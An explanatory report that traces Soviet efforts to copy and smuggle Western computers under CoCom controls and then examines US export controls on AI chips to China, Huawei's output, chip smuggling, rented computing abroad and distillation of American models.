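Ryad engineers followed IBM's overall design without reproducing any machine exactly. An IBM program failed when Hungarian engineers tried to run it on one Soviet model, but an East German model ran IBM's own operating system unchanged. The CIA thought that technical documents had helped the designers more than the IBM computers they obtained. Some of these documents were openly available, so controls on computer sales could not keep them from the designers.

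Making the computers was harder than designing them. Soviet and East German attempts to use IBM's design before 1969 failed because their electronic components were too poor, and components remained a weakness. Users also got little help with maintenance or software. The first Ryad model went into production in 1972, seven or eight years after the IBM original, and by then IBM was selling its successor, the 370.

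### Legal sales and illegal ones

In the early 1970s relations between the superpowers improved, and the United States had to decide which computers it could safely sell to the Soviet Union. *The Farewell Dossier* describes the study that Weiss led on this for President Nixon. The study predicted that the Soviet Union, which was short of both computers and foreign currency, would spend what money it had on the most powerful machines, which were also the most useful for nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. In March 1974 Nixon allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers than before, but banned sales of the largest and restricted the technology for making them.

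In the 1960s, Soviet buyers got around Western controls by setting up dummy companies with Western partners. These companies bought computers legally and smuggled them east, according to Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions*. American officials once intercepted such a computer and replaced it with sandbags.

Official visits also helped the Soviets. Senior Soviet computer specialists once got visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company of Mineola, Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip company to the trip, too late for the Defense Department to object.

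In chip technology, the Soviet Union mainly wanted manufacturing equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviets acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Before 1980 they also bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon that chipmakers need, which no export control covered at the time. Soviet factories copied Western chips closely, and their version of Intel's 8080A processor kept most of Intel's part number.

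### The Farewell papers

Western governments learned the scale of this effort from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 France told the United States about him and began sharing the 4,000 KGB documents he supplied. The documents listed more than 200 officers who collected technology abroad. The Defense Department's 1985 paper drew on the documents.

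Soviet collection of Western technology was highly organised. Twelve industrial ministries requested particular documents or machines, and a Military-Industrial Commission assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. In the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases. One request was for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370. By the early 1980s the agencies were bringing in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year.

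The American accounts give different success rates. Weiss writes that the KGB's technology officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requests, while the US Department of Defense reports that all the agencies together met about a third each year. Both figures could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors meet a third of the outstanding requests each year, after three years they will have met about 70 per cent of the original requests.

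The Defense Department thought the low yearly rate strongly suggested that export controls and other protections had some effect. That seems fair, but requests were also growing by about 15 per cent a year, so part of the backlog may simply reflect the ministries' rising demand.

The department also found that Western technology saved the Soviets up to two years on advanced research projects and up to five on newer ones. Yet the time needed to bring a new weapon into service stayed about the same, perhaps because the weapons had become more complicated. Stolen technology seems to have improved Soviet weapons more than it sped up their delivery.

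In January 1982, once American officials knew what the KGB wanted, Weiss proposed giving Soviet collectors products that would pass inspection and fail later. He reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, and he calls the programme a great success, though he is not a neutral judge because he proposed it. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

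### Longer lists and weaker enforcement

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow list, and less well afterwards. The lists grew partly because Soviet civilian industry also supplied the army. Trucks from a plant with Western equipment carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979. A 1976 Pentagon study had already argued for controlling manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. Presidents Carter and Reagan used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and officials knew that Congress would blame them for any sale that went wrong.

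Nixon relaxed some controls on computing in 1974. But even a fixed limit on performance covers more and more ordinary goods as computers improve. For example, if the limit is 100 times the power of an office computer, and office computers double in power every two years (both figures are invented), they will reach the limit in about 13 years. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

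By the 1970s, members were asking for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its allies did the same.

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved computer-controlled machine tools. A spy ring in the US Navy had warned the Soviet Union that American forces could track its submarines by their propeller noise, so in 1980 a Soviet trading organisation sought machines that could make quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned down earlier approaches but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules.

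King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four machine tools that could control nine axes of movement, for $17.4 million. CoCom barred exports of tools that could control three or more axes, and Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that these controlled two. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines as well.

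The sales stayed secret until December 1985, when a Japanese man involved in them wrote to CoCom, according to Wicken's *The Kongsberg/Toshiba affair*. Japan denied the American allegations several times before admitting the violation in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Japanese government also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year.

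Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union more than 100 control systems since 1974. Most were three-axis systems, which Wicken thinks hardly improved Soviet production. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and badly needed orders. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw CoCom's rules as a way to protect American industry.

Estimates of the damage that Toshiba's machine sales did to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The American figures were produced during a political fight. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that French machines were already in the Soviet Union, but American officials told doubters that Soviet submarines became quiet only after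 Toshiba's arrived. The Soviet navy's priorities may have changed too. According to Miasnikov, in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, it had cared more about speed than quietness in the 1960s. Toshiba's machines probably helped make the submarines quieter, but it is impossible to tell from the timing how much.

### How far behind?

Estimates of the Soviet lag vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

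| Period | Years behind | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1970 | More than 10 | Computers and microelectronics | Weiss |
| Mid-1970s | About 7 | General-purpose computers | CIA |
| Mid-1970s | 10–12 | Microelectronics | US Department of Defense |
| 1978 | 2–5 | Electronics | Maurice Mountain, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| Mid-1980s | 4–6 | Microelectronics | US Department of Defense |
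| 1986 | 8–9 | Chip industry | CIA |
| Late 1980s, forecast in 1980 | About 15 | General-purpose computers | CIA |
| Account published in 1994 | 15 | Computers and microelectronics | Roald Sagdeev, in Weiss |

The Defense Department's figures show the Soviet Union catching up quickly in chips, which the department attributed to years of illegal purchases. The department was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, and evidence of a shrinking lead helped its case. The CIA's 1986 estimate of the gap was about twice as large. For computers, the CIA had predicted in 1980 that the Soviet Union would fall further behind, and the figure from Sagdeev, who had been science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, suggests the prediction was right.

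### Controls, planning or copying?

Copying IBM made some delay unavoidable, because the Soviets could not start on a new model until they had information about it. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. The US Defense Department expected chips to take longer to copy as they grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing steps.

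The Soviet Union might not have done better with its own designs. Those designs would also have needed good components, and Soviet programmers would have had to write for themselves much of the software that came with IBM's design. The CIA thought that copying reduced the risks and sometimes saved time. The main drawback of copying probably came later, when the Soviet bloc had committed itself to following each new IBM model.

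Central planning probably explains more of the lag. A factory manager who stopped work to install new equipment might miss his production quota, and he had no competitor to worry about if he did nothing. Goods that the West sold legally give some idea of what might have happened without controls. Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand (Foreign Service Journal, 2025). The CIA concluded in a 1969 assessment that "the modus operandi of the Soviet system" delayed the introduction of new equipment even when the country imported it.

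James Noren, a CIA economist, later wrote that the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls because the United States often failed to get other countries to join in and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. Yet the CIA reported in the early 1980s that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of chips. If so, stricter enforcement might have slowed Soviet progress.

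Supporters of controls can also argue that bad Soviet planning made them more effective, as bad management did in Iraq. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first four propeller machines, and the contracts included five years of service. Soviet industry needed such help more than most, and buyers of smuggled equipment rarely get it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports authoritative, and Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. In his 1978 estimate, Mountain also credited controls with contributing to the American lead, although he ran the Pentagon's control programme and so had an interest in its success.

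Controls probably mattered most for the largest computers. Sagdeev thought the clearest sign of Soviet backwardness was the lack of a home-built supercomputer. Weiss points out that Soviet spies never obtained a design for one, that Soviet scientists could not build one alone, and that the 1974 ban had ended Western help. The ban made less difference for ordinary computers, since the Soviet Union could not have afforded to import many.

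Cappiello (2010), in a thesis on the computer controls of the 1960s, argues that Western and Soviet policies together widened the gap in computing far more than anyone had expected. Most of the evidence fits this view. Soviet computing would have lagged far behind even without the controls, but they made the lag somewhat larger and more expensive to reduce. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many years the controls added.

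The military value of the West's lead in chips is also uncertain. In 1985 the Defense Department judged that Soviet technology was at least roughly equal to the West's in the materials, explosives and sensors used in tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* therefore warns, with today's chip controls on China in mind, that a country can trail in technology for decades and still be a dangerous military rival.

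## AI chips and China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run the most capable AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. Like CoCom's controls on computers, these controls are meant to keep a rival behind. Far fewer firms can supply the technology this time. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Supporters of the controls credit them with much of this gap. Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a captive market, which will help China catch up.

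### Few suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and its American rival AMD designs some of the others. Both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the processors. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print the finest patterns. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from American Compass, which wants tighter controls, lists the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea as the countries whose firms lead in chipmaking machinery and factories. The United States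 is a partner of the other five, which makes chips a much better choke point than the machine tools and metals that Iraq bought.

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld an export licence since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. These machines can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer, costs more and spoils more chips.

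### What the rules cover

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 for "total processing performance". *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this score, which in effect multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scored slightly more.

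The controls initially covered only chips that met conditions on both processing performance and data link speed, so Nvidia slowed the data link and left the processor almost unchanged. It sold these chips, the A800 and H800, in China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS, the US export control office, dropped the data link condition and added limits on performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing performance score of about 2,370 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

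The 2022 rule also restricted sales of equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML and Japanese toolmakers could have filled many of the orders that American firms lost, so the United States pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose controls too. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines that September. Chinese factories bought heavily before these rules took effect. They also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

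In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have required licences to export AI chips to almost every country. About 18 close allies would have been largely exempt, and most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but the older limits on sales to China stayed in place.

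### The H20, the H200 and a reluctant buyer

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it agreed to allow them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, mainly because of the American ban.

Chinese officials then began to discourage purchases, partly by questioning whether the chips were secure. In December 2025 President Trump offered a much better chip, the H200, in return for a 25 per cent fee. Before then, Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one it could sell to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the H200 reduced the ratio to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule.

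The number of H200s that reached China is unclear. A committee of the House of Representatives published licensing records in November 2026. According to Inquisitr's summary, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments as stalled while Beijing promoted domestic chips.

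Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Beijing was almost certainly bargaining when it refused the H20, because China was too short of computing power to turn chips away for any other reason. But Beijing seems to have held back from the H200 too, which is more than six times as powerful. It may be waiting for an even better offer. The simpler explanation is that it wants Chinese chipmakers to have the customers, even if its AI companies have less computing power for a few years. Soviet ministries, by contrast, asked for far more Western technology than their agents could get.

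### The bills before Congress

By November 2026 many members of Congress wanted to take some of these decisions away from the administration. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling.
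- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in other countries.

The bills had been in Congress for months. Beijing had already objected in July to a plan to add three of them to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

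On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes the first three measures. McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. He says it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The MATCH Act is weaker than the original version, but he says it would still block sales of several advanced tools that suppliers can sell to China today.

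As of 9 December the House had not yet voted. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the measures within days. An analyst quoted in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) said President Trump would find the bill hard to veto because it also contains military spending he wants. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since Trump had already declined to let Nvidia sell China a version of that chip. The equipment measure could matter more in the long run, because China's chip factories still depend on foreign machines.

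### How good Chinese chips are

Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips in September 2025. McGuire compared it with Nvidia's plans and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio would reach 17 in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI puts the ratio at about 7 in 2026 and 17.5 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei plans to approach the power of a late-2024 Nvidia chip in late 2028, a lag of about four years.

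The Ascend 950 is also weaker on paper than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Huawei probably chose a weaker design because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, struggles to make large chips without defects. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. A standard approximation for the share of dies without defects is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. If 40 per cent of the larger dies work, about 58 per cent of the smaller ones should. SMIC can also fit about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies on each wafer, so it gets roughly 2.4 times as many working dies per wafer.

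The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, about double the share a year earlier. It had reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable chips. These figures are old and come from unnamed insiders, but they suggest that SMIC was improving quickly from a poor start.

Comparing only arithmetic speed understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some tasks. When a company runs a finished model, memory speed often matters more than processor speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of Huawei's 950 with better memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Distant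 chips in such a large system communicate more slowly, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this matters. Huawei's software is also years behind Nvidia's.

### How many China can make

Several researchers have multiplied the power of each company's chips by the number it makes. McGuire deliberately favoured Huawei in his widely quoted forecast of 4 per cent for 2026. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited a lower estimate from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, which compared Huawei with the United States as a whole.

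| Estimate | When made | Huawei's output in 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | December 2025 | 4% of Nvidia's | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | Under 3% of Nvidia's | 1% in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | June 2026 | 1–2% of US output | Not given |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's, 6% at most | About 1% through 2028 with only Chinese HBM |

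Huawei has made more chips than many forecasters expected. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In his generous case, McGuire assumed 800,000, double the highest public estimate he had found for finished chips, and Epoch AI now thinks 800,000 is about right. For 2026, Epoch estimates 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases. Huawei's share stays small because Nvidia is also growing and makes much more powerful chips.

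Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory. The other 510,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Most of these are 910Cs, which are more powerful than the 950s, so the 510,000 chips provide about two-fifths of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Its forecast of 1 per cent through 2028 leaves out chips with ordinary memory, so it will be too low if Huawei keeps making those in large numbers.

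Huawei's processor sales up to early 2026 are also poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs, which need two dies each, and 600,000 910Bs, which need one. TSMC's dies could have supplied all of these chips, which needed about 2.4 million dies in total, although SMIC certainly made some of them. The 950 is a better test because it depends much more on SMIC.

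How much computing power China has lost to the controls depends on how many chips it would have bought without them, not on Nvidia's total output. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026 and Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000. If Chinese firms still bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, or about 5.5 million with Huawei's chips included. That is about six times Huawei's output alone. With frontier compute growing about fourfold a year, a sixfold difference corresponds to a delay of roughly 15 months.

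This estimate is very rough. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, all of which shorten the delay. It also assumes Beijing would have let its companies buy freely. But the delay would lengthen if Chinese supply kept growing more slowly than the frontier.

American licensing decisions can change these figures quickly. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so if the 879,868 approved chips were all H200s and all arrived, they would match the computing power of Huawei's whole 2026 production.

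### The view from above Horinger

Production figures don't show how much computing power a single Chinese company can assemble in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings.

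They concluded that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Two weeks later Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* raised its estimate for the American site to the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent, or between about 2 and 10 per cent across the whole range for Horinger.

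Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the search could have missed a larger one. China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the main obstacle. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

### Smuggled chips

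Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Huang's statements imply that Nvidia made 2 to 2.5 million AI chips in 2024, so the middle figure would be only about 6 per cent of its output. It would still be a large number for China, since 140,000 chips as powerful as the H100 would more than fill Horinger.

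Prosecutions reveal only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. American prosecutors also allege that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which the company denies. The American Action Forum, a policy institute sceptical of wider controls, points out that officials cannot track AI chips effectively in large numbers. The Chip Security Act is meant to address this weakness.

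Smuggling memory would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered what would happen if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from about 1 per cent of Nvidia's to about 11 per cent.

### Did the controls make China build its own?

Critics of the controls can point to how fast Nvidia lost the Chinese market. Nvidia claimed a 95 per cent share before the controls. In 2025 it had 55 per cent and Chinese firms had 41 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that its share had fallen to zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from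 $7.5 billion. Much of that money would once have gone to Nvidia.

The usual reply is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. In 2014 its government published a national plan for the chip industry and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan, more than $20 billion at the time. In 2015 it adopted targets for making most of its chips at home. American Compass concludes that selling China chips or equipment would only help it achieve a goal it already has.

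China started early, but a government can want a domestic industry for years without getting companies to buy from it. Eight years after the plan, Chinese AI companies still overwhelmingly chose Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason to accept worse chips and help improve them. Huawei turned to SMIC for its advanced chips after the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the wider controls. The study of the 2007 rule on dual-use exports to China found a similar effect: affected firms raised their research spending by about half.

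Export controls on chips give Huawei more customers, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it could not meet Chinese demand, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Losing some orders to Nvidia would therefore hardly reduce Huawei's production now, but it could reduce the prices Huawei can charge and its customers' interest in making its software work.

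That software has caused trouble, though it could improve as more companies use it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for part of the work of running models. But the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI companies are using more domestic chips but still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them.

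Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the gap will last. They see little evidence that performance gaps created by controls persist for long, and they cite Britain's attempt during the Industrial Revolution to keep its textile machinery from rivals, which failed completely. However, an emigrating mechanic could build a spinning machine abroad from memory, while a modern chip factory needs machines from dozens of specialised suppliers. The British example may therefore be a better guide to what happens over several decades than to the next five years. Brookings, another Washington think tank, argues that extending controls to third countries would mostly isolate American companies.

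How long the gap lasts will probably depend on lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, and thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

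China has made more progress on EUV than many outsiders thought possible. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers, that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines were not used to make commercial chips until 2019. The Shenzhen team should be faster, because it knows that the method works and includes people who have worked on it before.

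## Open models, published methods and rented computing in Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, yet on most tests their best models trail the American ones by only a few months. One reason is that they can get much of what goes into a model without importing chips. A Chinese company can read published research, download another developer's model, train its own model on an American model's answers, or rent chips in another country. It still needs chips to train and run its models, but fewer of its own.

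### Papers and downloads

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. American companies now keep more to themselves. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it was trained when it released the model in 2023. But competitors can still learn from each new American model what is possible and look for a cheaper way to do it. Chinese developers publish many of the methods they find.

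*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the compute needed to train a model that matches an older one falls each year by a median of about 16-fold across levels of performance, and a mean of about 60-fold.

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. If compute alone decided how good a model is, and frontier compute grew fourfold a year, that gap would mean a lag of 21 months. At the estimated rates of catching up, the lag would be 7 to 11 months. Kimi K2.5 actually came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's general index less than six months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5.5 is eight points above GPT-5 on that index. Better methods may not explain all of this, because a model that had learned from an American one would also appear to need little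 compute.

An open-weight model spares its users the cost of training their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that American companies such as Meta pioneered these releases but Chinese companies now lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies now have little to gain from downloading American models, although they can build on one another's.

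An open model's download does not include everything needed to reproduce or run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. The largest models also need a lot of hardware. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, these would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more.

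### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek tested how well this works in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a mid-sized Alibaba model on 800,000 examples prepared with its own, much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 73 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the original Alibaba model by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, the model solved only 47 per cent.

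Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and not every exchange makes a useful example, but even a fraction of the 16 million could help improve a model.

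In July 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for this in K3's test results. K3 rivalled the best American models at some kinds of coding but was much weaker at hacking. Distillation would produce this gap if Anthropic's safeguards had stopped its models from answering questions about hacking. But the pattern is only weak evidence, because hacking tests often involve long chains of steps, which Chinese models handle less well anyway.

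A company that relies on distillation can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake it, because its progress depends on the leader's. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that governments should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, and identify distillation as important and relatively easy to reduce. If they are right about its importance, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress, though nobody knows by how much.

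### Renting chips abroad

For years American rules restricted chip sales to China but mostly let Chinese companies use the same chips in other countries. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train the model that made it famous.

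That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in South-East Asia. No reliable total exists for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but the size of these two companies suggests that it is substantial. Estimates of the chips inside China do not include this rented computing power.

### What DeepSeek showed in 2025

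DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. The company said it had trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost of $5.6 million. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day as investors sold its shares, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

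DeepSeek's models were good. On a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* puts V3 within a point and a half of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a fifth as much compute to train as the original GPT-4, which is far weaker. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month after R1, took about eight times as much compute, and scored only slightly higher.

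R1 is a poor test of the controls, however, because DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, while the 2022 rule still allowed their sale. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

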